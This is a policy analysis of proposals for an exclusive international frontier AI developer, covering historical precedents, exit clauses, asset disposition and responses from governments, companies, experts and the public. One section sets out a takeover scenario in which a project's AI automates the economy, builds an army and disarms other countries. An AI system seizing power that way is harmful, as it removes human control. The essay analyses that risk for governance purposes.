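|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved domain | Sites that contractors give up, shared with developing countries | All training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, unless the project approves it |
| Operator | Two staff inside the Authority's secretariat | A new international laboratory | An existing AI company under contract |
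| Funding | None owed by members for its operations | No budget in the proposal | Shares sold to governments and companies |
| Technology | Open market or a joint-venture partner | Its own research, starting from the largest existing models | The contractor's |
| Main pressure on holdouts | Members refuse to recognise their mining rights | The promise of shared benefits | No frontier chips, and no AI trade for countries not in good standing |

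Developing countries wanted the Enterprise to be the only seabed miner, but negotiators reduced its share to a claim on half of the sites before it began operating. The governments with mining companies could refuse to join, and nobody else knew how to mine the seabed. The United States and China have similar leverage in negotiations over AI. Any government that proposes MAGIC should expect a counter-offer in which companies keep training frontier models under licence alongside the international laboratory.

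A parallel system for AI might not be a bad outcome. A company that wanted to train a very large model could buy the laboratory an equal amount of computing power. Chips of the same type are interchangeable, so dividing them fairly would be much easier than dividing an ore field. But the companies would still race one another, and ending that race is a main purpose of the monopoly.

The 1982 design was weak on funding because it relied on members' promises to pay once the treaty was in force. The 1994 Agreement cancelled that obligation before the Enterprise had bought any ships. An international AI developer could avoid this problem by collecting several years' funding and taking delivery of its chips before the ban on other developers began. This would also shorten the period in which companies were forbidden to do frontier work and the international developer could not yet do it.

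MAGIC would need the engineers and methods of the companies it replaced. The seabed treaty's requirement that competitors hand over technology for a fair price was a major reason the United States stayed out, and AI companies would probably resist such a requirement even more strongly. Intelsat for AGI avoids the problem by hiring one of the AI companies, an arrangement similar to the joint ventures in the 1994 agreement. Its bargaining position would still be better than the Enterprise's. A mining company that dislikes the Enterprise's terms can seek its own contract from the Authority or apply to NOAA, but an AI company that turned down the project would have no legal way to train a frontier model in any member country.

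The seabed case is most discouraging on the problem of holdouts. The members of the 1982 Convention changed the treaty for everyone in the hope that the United States would join. Negotiators of an AI treaty could instead write each concession so that it takes effect only when the country that asked for it ratifies. A firm with a licence under the treaty should also lose it automatically if it applies to a non-member for permission to do the same work, as The Metals Company has done. The Authority can cancel a contract only for serious, persistent and wilful violations or for defying a final ruling, and only after the contractor has had a chance to go to court. Its inquiry had lasted a year when the tribunal let it continue, long enough for an AI company to complete four training runs of 87 days each.

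### How far the seabed differs from AI

The Enterprise's record is weaker evidence against international operators than it appears, because nobody else has mined the deep seabed commercially either, including companies that had the capital and equipment the Enterprise lacked. Metal prices fell in the 1980s, and mines on land could supply the market at lower cost. The 1994 Agreement mentions the "prolonged delay" in commercial mining. Even a fully funded Enterprise might sensibly have waited. The record does show how easily governments stop supporting an operator that nobody urgently needs.

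Frontier AI already has paying customers, so an exclusive developer could support itself from sales, which the Enterprise never could. But that revenue also gives AI companies and their investors much more to lose than the mining firms of the 1970s had, and more money to lobby against a monopoly. The AI developer would also have less time. Nodules stay on the seabed, so if nobody else mines the Enterprise's sites, their value in ten years will depend on the price of nickel. If the AI developer took ten years to organise itself, better algorithms would by then have put much of the frontier reserved for it within reach of ordinary computers.

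The largest difference between seabed mining and AI is security. No government feared that another country's nodule mine would threaten its survival, so none had a strong reason to stop unlicensed mining or to pay for an alternative. Governments that feared a rival's AI would have reason to do both. But fear also makes a leading country less willing to share. The United States had its own seabed mining law for 45 years without issuing a commercial mining permit. It began to hurry in 2025, when its government came to see the minerals as a matter of national security and wanted supplies under American control. A government that thought AI decisive for its security would probably be at least as reluctant to leave it to an international operator.

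## When the monopoly would end

The Enterprise lost its funding and its claim on other miners' technology before it began work. An exclusive AI developer that succeeded might become too powerful to close. Governments would have accepted its monopoly as a safety measure, but the monopoly would also bring the developer's leading members money and power, so they would have reasons to keep concluding that the danger remained.

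Ending the monopoly too early is also risky, because companies would resume their race with better algorithms than they had when it stopped. If members dropped a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP all at once, developers could immediately attempt training runs the size of Grok 4's, 500 times larger, without having learned from the sizes in between. Raising the limit gradually would be safer. If it doubled every six months, it would take about four and a half years to reach that size, and regulators could stop raising it if a model behaved badly.

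### What could trigger the end

A treaty could end the monopoly or require a review of it on a fixed date, after a finding that AI is safe, when AI reaches a stated capability, or after a vote.

| Trigger | Closest example | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | New terms for Intelsat for AGI, due by 2045 | Nobody can stop the date, but any government whose agreement is necessary can stop the talks |
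| Safety finding | Miotti's draft treaty | The agency that assesses the evidence |
| Capability event | New terms for Intelsat for AGI, due within five years of AGI | Whoever chooses the experts who decide that AGI exists |
| Vote | Amendment of the MIRI agreement | The United States or China |

If the monopoly ends on a fixed date, that date may arrive before anyone knows how to make AI safe. Members could use the moment when AI reaches a specified capability to renegotiate, but they shouldn't lift the ban on other developers then, because the technology has just become more dangerous. A vote lets members take everything into account, but the monopoly continues if they disagree. The best treaty would probably set a date for a mandatory review and require both an independent safety finding and a vote before anyone relaxed the ban.

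The MAGIC proposal has no clause that would end the monopoly. The monopoly would continue whether the research succeeds or fails, because the laboratory would either move on to more capable systems or stop and wait. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the compute limit for everyone else to fall in the meantime.

*A Narrow Path* also doesn't say when the monopoly would end, though it divides its plan into phases. Its 20 years are a minimum period without superintelligence, not a limit on how long GUARD operates. The plan's executive summary ends with humanity building the scientific foundations for transformative AI, and includes no later phase in which GUARD closes or other developers resume the reserved work.

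Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would allow its proposed agency to lift the moratorium threshold if the agency acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would be judging its own work, and evidence that one careful laboratory can build such systems safely does not show that every company can. The preamble also includes the condition that the necessary governance be in place first, but the clause on lifting the threshold omits it. A separate article bans AGI and superintelligence regardless of compute, so that ban would remain after the threshold was lifted. The draft has no amendment procedure for removing it.

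### Does a halt need an exit plan?

Under the MIRI agreement, a review conference would meet every three years, but it could not end the halt. Fundamental changes would need an amendment that both the United States and China accept. According to MIRI's summary, the halt is meant to be temporary, to buy time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds.

Some critics say this is not an exit plan. They want governments to take control of AI development and then let supervised developers slowly build more capable systems, up to the most powerful ones that people can reliably control. Researchers could run experiments on these systems and use them to help with safety research. Some critics have run war games of long halts and report that the agreements often broke down. If a halt is likely to collapse, the amount of safety research finished beforehand matters, and a broad ban on AI research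 would slow that work.

Defenders reply that the agreement creates a body able to change the rules once developers can make a credible case for safety. They think people who know more should write the detailed test later. They add that a research team needing more computing power could ask for it. They also doubt that AI systems capable of solving the hardest safety problems would be controllable. They think the critics' plan is no better on this point, because it too depends on somebody judging when to proceed.

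The critics answer that once the body starts approving more capable systems, the halt becomes the same as their own plan, except that years of experiments will not have been done. This is a fair point if AI somewhat more capable than today's can be controlled. Otherwise, those experiments are the danger the halt is meant to prevent.

The defenders are right that nobody can write a reliable safety test for superintelligence today, but a treaty can still specify who assesses the evidence, how often, and what happens if they disagree. The MIRI agreement is weakest on disagreement, because one government could keep the halt in place after the other had accepted the evidence, and the second government's only remedy would be to withdraw. Requiring a government to publish its reasons for refusing would at least make it harder to use safety as an excuse.

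### The interim clause of Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's draft treaty describes its terms as interim. Members must make "definitive arrangements" no more than five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The 2045 deadline applies even if AGI is never built.

The clause depends on the treaty's definition of AGI, which, read literally, includes physical work. Even if the project's AI systems outperformed every scientist, the five years would not begin while a robot plumber still cost more than a human one. Forethought's earlier report on the satellite organisation limited its definition to cognitive tasks, which would start the five-year period sooner.

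An expert committee may decide when AGI exists, "if necessary". The draft does not specify who appoints the committee or who decides whether one is necessary. Neither decision is listed as needing a two-thirds majority, so the United States could presumably make both alone. It would also gain the most from a late finding that AGI exists, because the interim terms give it 52% of the equity.

The clause sets a deadline for new arrangements but includes no default if the talks fail. It does not end the old arrangements, and treaties normally stay in force until their terms or their members end them. A deadlock would therefore most likely leave the interim treaty in place, which gives the United States little reason to compromise. It would be worse if the treaty lapsed, because the ban would end while the project's data centres, half of them on American soil, kept running.

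A better default would penalize the members who benefit from delay. For example, the American share of the votes could fall by a few percentage points for every year without a new agreement. The other founders should insist on this at the start, when the United States still needs their chips and money. Adding it later would require an amendment, which the United States could block.

### How the satellite organisation changed its terms

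The original Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a dominant country can honour an interim clause. The interim agreements of 1964 required the United States to convene negotiations on permanent ones. European governments wanted this commitment because they expected American technological dominance to decline, which would strengthen their position. American negotiators expected to make the commitment in exchange for early control, and tried to prolong the interim period for as long as they could.

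Intelsat's 1964 agreement set a target of January 1970 for replacing its interim terms but kept them in force until new ones replaced them. Its governing committee reported on the options in December 1968, and the first conference opened in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970 that became the basis for a draft. Governments agreed on the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date, once two-thirds of the members had signed.

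Forethought's history reports that the new agreements capped US votes at 40%, however much the country used the system, and transferred management from the American company Comsat to Intelsat itself, with a transition until 1979. They also created a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the interim terms had prohibited.

Competition eventually ended the Intelsat arrangement, first from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, then from regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Cheaper rivals in rich countries forced Intelsat to lower its prices there, and its rules against price discrimination required it to lower them in poorer countries too. After the Cold War, the United States also had much less interest in winning those countries over. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

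An AI monopoly might not weaken in the same way, because its members would ban competing developers, while Intelsat's members had no power to ban fibre-optic cables. The developer might also use its AI to increase its lead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would be less willing to trade away future influence if it expected to become more dominant. Early decisions would also last longer. A satellite operator can replace its satellites after a few years, but the values given to a powerful AI system could influence every later negotiation.

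### A project that becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the developer might become too powerful to replace. The project's governing board would have the final say over its AI, so after a large intelligence explosion it would control systems far more capable than any outside the project. Those systems might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Nobody could then force the board to hand power back, though it could still choose to.

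The argument depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project. Forethought says nobody knows whether an explosion would have these features. Given MacAskill's own doubts, this is a scenario to prepare for rather than expect.

In Forethought's analysis, shared control could make the project harder to stop from outside. If a company ran the project, its home government could seize it, and if a single government ran it, other countries could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. An alliance that contained the whole chip supply chain would be less exposed to either threat. Forethought still prefers an alliance of democracies because its members could restrain one another if one became authoritarian. The members would be the main check on the project, which makes the voting rules and kill switches more important.

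Forethought also recommends a time limit on the project's governance. It thinks that designing a good world government is too difficult now and that people would do it better after more thought and with AI's help. But the AI advisers would come from the project whose powers were under discussion, so other governments would need advisers they could test themselves.

Five years might also be too long. Forethought's case for the project includes a scenario in which the economy doubles every year. By the end of the interim period, it would be 32 times as large, and members with little control over the project would have lost most of their bargaining power. The clause would probably fail in this fast scenario, which is the main reason for having it, though it would probably work if AI progressed slowly.

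Forethought's proposed convention on the intelligence explosion would start talks earlier. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed set capability thresholds, and to invite other countries to draft treaties. An expert panel, guided by benchmarks, would decide when AI had crossed the thresholds, which should come early enough that other countries can still make credible threats. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to discuss limits on further AI development, new weapons, the ownership of resources in space, and the rights of digital beings. Forethought describes enforcement and the technical details as uncertain.

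If an exclusive developer already existed, its members could use the same trigger to replace its interim terms. But a month is very short, given that Intelsat's members needed 27 months from their first conference to agree on a text about satellites. The convention could succeed only if governments had negotiated most of the treaties beforehand or extended the pause. A false alarm could also make governments unwilling to pause a second time.

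### What would replace it

None of the designs fully settles what would happen to the developer's assets. The table gives the most natural arrangement for each outcome.

| Outcome | Weights | Chips | Staff | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed competition | Project licenses them to approved companies | Project sells or rents them to licence holders | Free to join competitors | Regulators approve training case by case |
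| Permanent public utility | Project keeps them and sells access | Project keeps them | Remain international employees | Continues for everyone else |
| Privatisation | A company buys them | The company buys them | Transfer to the company | Ends, or protects a private monopoly |
| Continued prohibition | Inspectors seal or destroy those above the limit | Run permitted models under monitoring | Move to other research | Extends to the project |
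| Constitutional settlement | New political institutions control them | The same institutions control or divide them | Answer to courts and elected representatives | Becomes part of the new constitution |

Licensed competition could resemble the model Bostrom favours, with regulated companies owned by investors around the world. This would require the project to release its scientists from their non-compete clauses, which have no time limit in the MAGIC proposal. If the clauses stayed in force, new companies could have chips and licences but few staff who knew how to develop frontier AI.

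A public utility would be easiest to set up, because almost nothing would change. It would need the price controls and outside inspection that other utilities have, and a regular vote on whether the ban was still necessary, because without them it would be the original monopoly with no promise to end.

Privatisation could happen before any renegotiation. Forethought's draft treaty lets members with two-thirds of the votes transfer the project's intellectual property, and the right to commercialise it, to private companies. The United States could hold that many votes alone if few other governments bought shares. Intelsat already had competitors when its members sold it, but an AI company that bought the project while the ban continued would have none. The treaty should forbid such a sale until licensed rivals can operate.

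If the prohibition continued, hundreds of people would have dangerous knowledge that they could not lawfully use in their old jobs. MIRI cites a useful precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work. Members would also have to check that no government had kept a copy of the weights, which would be much harder than counting chips.

Members negotiating a constitutional settlement would have to decide how to represent people. Forethought warns that one vote per person could let a country gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. It therefore prefers fixed voting weights, but admits that these could become badly disproportionate as populations changed. The settlement would need a way to revise the weights without giving any single country control of the process.

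The project could also give up its power by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders. Publication would end the monopoly permanently, because nobody could recall the copies, and it would make the models available to people who wanted to misuse them. Handing over the weights would give fewer people access but could help those leaders stay in office indefinitely. Both steps would be harder to reverse than a mistaken licence or a premature sale, so they should require more than the two-thirds of votes set in Forethought's draft for releasing weights.

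## How governments, companies, experts and the public have responded

Governments that call for international control of AI usually want an organisation that sets standards or inspects models, and sometimes they also want slower development. A government can support either without supporting a monopoly on frontier work. The table sorts the main public statements by what they support.

| Statement | Exclusive developer | Some international body | Slower development |
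|---|---|---|---|
| Trump at the UN, September 2026 | Rejects international control in general | Rejects | Rejects |
| China's proposal of 2025 | Not mentioned | Supports | Not mentioned |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Not mentioned | Would explore one | Not mentioned |
| Macron at the UN, September 2026 | Wants a joint developer, with no stated ban on others | Supports one in a separate speech | Not mentioned |
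| Paris Call, November 2026 | Not mentioned | Would study a mechanism for cooperation | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's text of 2023 | Suggests a similar project as one option | Supports | Suggests as another option |
| Hassabis's proposal of 2025 | Wants a joint laboratory, with no stated ban on others | Supports | Not mentioned |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Not mentioned | Supports global coordination | Supports |

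### The United States and China

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He did not mention an exclusive developer, which would involve far more international control than anything other leaders proposed that week. He also promised not to stifle the growth of the AI industry, which he said the Justice Department would watch.

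Trump objects to sharing power over AI with other countries, but not to the American government having it. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that he claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies in the same post where he called the existential threat a hoax. His administration used some of that power in June to tell Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models. The company took the models offline to comply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The administration has relied on a voluntary accord with leading companies for domestic safety rules.

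After the June order, the G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The partners would get access without a vote, roughly as allies would under Belfield's proposal. Intelsat for AGI would require Washington to go much further and let other governments help decide when to deploy a model. MacAskill thinks the United States might accept this, but the events of 2026 make that look less likely.

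China has proposed its own international organisation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization to coordinate rules and help poorer countries use the technology. A year later President Xi said that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. His objection is to American dominance and does not imply that China would close its own frontier projects. He could make the same objection to Intelsat for AGI, which would have an American majority.

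American and Chinese officials also discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026) reports that Washington announced a dialogue after the two presidents met in September. Such talks could help build the trust that a joint project would need, but a channel for warnings is mainly useful to governments that expect to keep separate projects.

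### The leaders' call and the Paris Call

The statement with the most government support is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed it, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

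The call asks companies to adopt safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. This last function resembles the trigger in Forethought's proposed convention on the intelligence explosion, but it would not require anyone to pause.

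The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the world leaders' statement on frontier AI as a call for binding safety measures, which is a generous reading because the statement itself is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* says it does not explicitly suggest a slowdown. The statement also includes no joint laboratory or ban on training runs.

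Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested as a site for MAGIC, was among the first signatories. So were four of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. The first signatories did not include the other five, which are Britain, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The Netherlands is home to the maker of the most advanced lithography machines, so the four that signed would have some leverage over chip supplies, but they could not found Intelsat for AGI without the United States.

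António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call. He wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and asked for "responsible pacing" in his address to the General Assembly, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) describes the UN's existing scientific panel on AI and its forum where governments discuss AI rules, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, but neither body develops AI.

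In November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened governments, companies and researchers at a meeting that produced the Paris Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, better warnings of serious incidents and clearer responsibility for harm. They will also publish non-sensitive test results in a shared repository. The French government's communiqué specifies no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

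Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the six governments that signed. The US treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on the list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That flexibility makes a testing agreement easier to reach, but it would ruin a monopoly, which needs every member to enforce the same ban.

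### Joint developers that would ban nobody

Macron has come closest to endorsing an international developer. At the General Assembly, he proposed that countries unwilling to depend on the United States or China pool their computing power and money to build a shared, open-source frontier model, according to Interfax's *Макрон предостерег от монополии США и Китая на ИИ*.

Publishing a frontier model would defeat the purpose of MAGIC, and Macron's stated aim is almost the opposite of a monopoly. In another speech, he supported an international AI organisation so that the best models would not end up "in the hands of a few", according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a left-wing candidate in the next French presidential election who is outside Macron's camp, praised that proposal.

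*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) had already set out a similar project in more detail. Twenty-nine researchers and policy specialists wrote the memo, and a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which hosts it, led the drafting. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. One of the co-authors is Yoshua Bengio, whose 2023 essays Hausenloy and colleagues cited for their fallback plan of a few coordinated laboratories.

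The blueprint does not ban other developers. It assumes that American and Chinese projects will continue, and says the partnership could be useful without leading the field. Members would get guaranteed access to models, stronger economies and armed forces, and more influence in negotiations over AI rules. They would share a few core facilities, contribute money or equipment, and divide licensing rights. Appointed leaders would run the project day to day so that governments did not have to agree on every decision.

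One estimate puts the AI computing power of the United States in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, and that of the other six G7 countries together at 79,000. Five planned European "gigafactories" are expected to add at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If those chips performed like H100s and worked together without delays, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the Intelsat for AGI threshold, in about 58 days.

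Money is a harder problem. The blueprint projects that the leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, roughly the EU's total existing commitment. It projects that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion that year, with costs growing 2.4 times a year. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $38 billion in 2030, far below the $1 trillion that MacAskill expects by then. If he is closer to right, the bridge powers probably could not keep up, though the blueprint suggests that better algorithms could let them spend less than their rivals.

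The blueprint's evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China, but this includes anyone born in one. A scientist who left India as a student and has worked at an American company for twenty years would count, even if she didn't want to leave.

An exclusive developer would have to shut down this partnership or absorb it. Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 chips, could exceed MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 hours if its chips matched H100s. The partnership would also add another competitor, the objection that *A CERN for AI is a distraction* raises to joint laboratories in general. However, governments with a working frontier project would have something to trade in negotiations over a single developer. The blueprint acknowledges that they would still depend on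 chips that the United States could refuse to sell.

### Companies and their employees

OpenAI came closest to the idea in May 2023, when its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They suggested that the leading developers coordinate, either through a government-created project that "many current efforts become part of" or through a collective agreement to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They also wanted an equivalent of the IAEA to inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power.

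The first option would bring much of frontier AI development into one project, as in the fourth phase of Belfield's partnership. But the text contains no commitment by OpenAI to join such a project, and no call for governments to forbid companies from staying outside it. The proposal for an inspectorate covering every project above a threshold also implies that there would be more than one such project.

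In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would judge whether a project qualified, and a new laboratory like MAGIC would not be close to AGI when it opened, so the promise would not help governments start an exclusive developer. It might help an exclusive developer that had hired a leading company, as Intelsat for AGI would, to bring OpenAI in later.

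In his more recent statements, Altman leaves development to companies. At the G7 summit in June 2026, he asked for an international forum that would set testing standards and analyse risks. Japan Today quotes him as saying, "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules." An exclusive developer would change who develops the technology as well as who makes the rules.

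Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for a "CERN for AGI". In early 2025 he described it as an international research collaboration to make frontier development as safe as possible. He would pair it with an inspectorate like the IAEA and a supervisory body involving many countries. The inspectorate would monitor unsafe projects, so other developers would presumably still exist. The collaboration, like CERN, would have no legal monopoly.

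Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September 2026 asking developers to slow the pace of improvement. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), reports that he also promised independent evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems, much like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise within hours, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown.

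Amodei promised to let outsiders watch Anthropic's frontier work, but he did not offer to hand that work to an international laboratory. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI did not offer to do so in the Paris Call either. Developers agreed in it to disclose known risks, help qualified outsiders test their models and create ways to interrupt a model's operation. If companies carried out these measures well, a system of several licensed developers could work better, which would weaken the case for a monopoly.

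More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have gone further than their employers in one respect, by asking the US government to back an international slowdown. This is good evidence that concern about speed extends well beyond a few executives, but little evidence about whether the employees would accept a single international employer for all frontier researchers, with MAGIC's background checks, lifestyle monitoring and non-compete agreements.

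### What experts say about a single developer

Landemore and Tang argue that governments can slow frontier AI development without putting it under "a single world power". They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only if he fears that the others will leave first.

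Suppose each of two countries gains 10 if both slow down, 6 if it races, whatever the other does, and nothing if it slows down alone. A country should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same, because its expected gain is more than 6. Inspections that raise its confidence from 50% to 70% would change its decision. Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness that both sides trust, and propose a citizens' assembly independent of companies and national governments.

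The argument depends on neither country gaining more from racing alone than from a shared slowdown. If racing alone were worth more, say 12, each country would do better to race whatever the other did. Inspections could still detect a breach, but the members would have to punish it heavily enough to make racing unattractive. MacAskill fears this situation in an intelligence explosion. An exclusive developer would then be easier to justify, but governments would also be more tempted to break the agreement that created it.

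In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed merging Western AGI projects, mainly because a merger would give one project too much power. They also found it unclear whether a merger would reduce racing or improve security. An international board could spread a single project's power among governments, but only if smaller members had enough votes to restrain the largest, which MacAskill's draft treaty does not reliably give them.

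Other experts want stronger rules for several developers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants every country to require licenses for AI systems before development and again before release. Aguirre, its president, also calls for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but the institute's statement includes no exemption for any laboratory.

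In a commentary that PYMNTS summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that middle powers make access to their markets depend on testing and independent audits. These countries could start without American or Chinese consent, which is an advantage over founding an exclusive developer. But they could not use market access to constrain an army, or a company that trains a model only for its own research.

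### How the advocates' positions have moved

Hausenloy and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by describing their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". Miotti, a co-author, then helped write *A Narrow Path*, which keeps the laboratory but adds the 20-year prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI, which he leads, drafted the 2026 British bill that would ban superintelligence outright.

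In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) also puts prohibition first, urging governments to act now and not wait for "another warning shot". This is a clear change of emphasis from 2023, but it does not show that he has abandoned the idea of an international laboratory. A ban on superintelligence could coexist with a laboratory that built less capable systems, as GUARD would. He could also want the laboratory later and regard the ban as more urgent.

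When Forethought published its series on international AGI projects in January 2026, it said it had no current plans to continue this research, but gave no reason. It is unclear whether MacAskill's own doubts influenced the decision.

After these changes, the proposal for an exclusive developer has fewer active promoters than proposals for a ban or an inspectorate. This affects its political prospects more than its merits. But many details of the designs still need work, and it is less clear who will do it.

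### What polls have asked the public

In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours stricter regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters. Asked whether the country should slow down or speed up AI development, 72% chose slowing down and 8% chose speeding up. This shows support for a slower pace, but someone who wanted a few extra months of testing could give the same answer as someone who wanted a worldwide moratorium.

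In a British survey published in June 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about 4,000 people what would make them more comfortable with AI. The most popular answer, chosen by 62%, was laws and regulations to prohibit some uses and guide the others. Most of the survey concerned existing uses such as facial recognition, so it is weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence and no evidence of who they think should build it.

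ControlAI commissioned a more direct YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults in January 2025. It found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. The first result is consistent with either licensing companies or creating an international laboratory. The second suggests that many people might oppose MAGIC if they knew it would eventually try to build such systems.

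The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults later in 2025 and reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development to continue. The 64% includes both people who might accept an exclusive developer's research and people who would reject it, so supporters of MAGIC and supporters of a permanent ban could both cite it.

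ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute campaign for restrictions, and the wording of a question can affect answers about a technology that few people have studied. Wording alone is unlikely to explain the large majorities, but none of these questions mentioned an international monopoly. A better poll would ask people to choose between licensed companies, one international laboratory and a halt for everyone, and tell them which governments would control the laboratory. Americans and people elsewhere might answer differently if they knew that the US government would have 52% of the equity.
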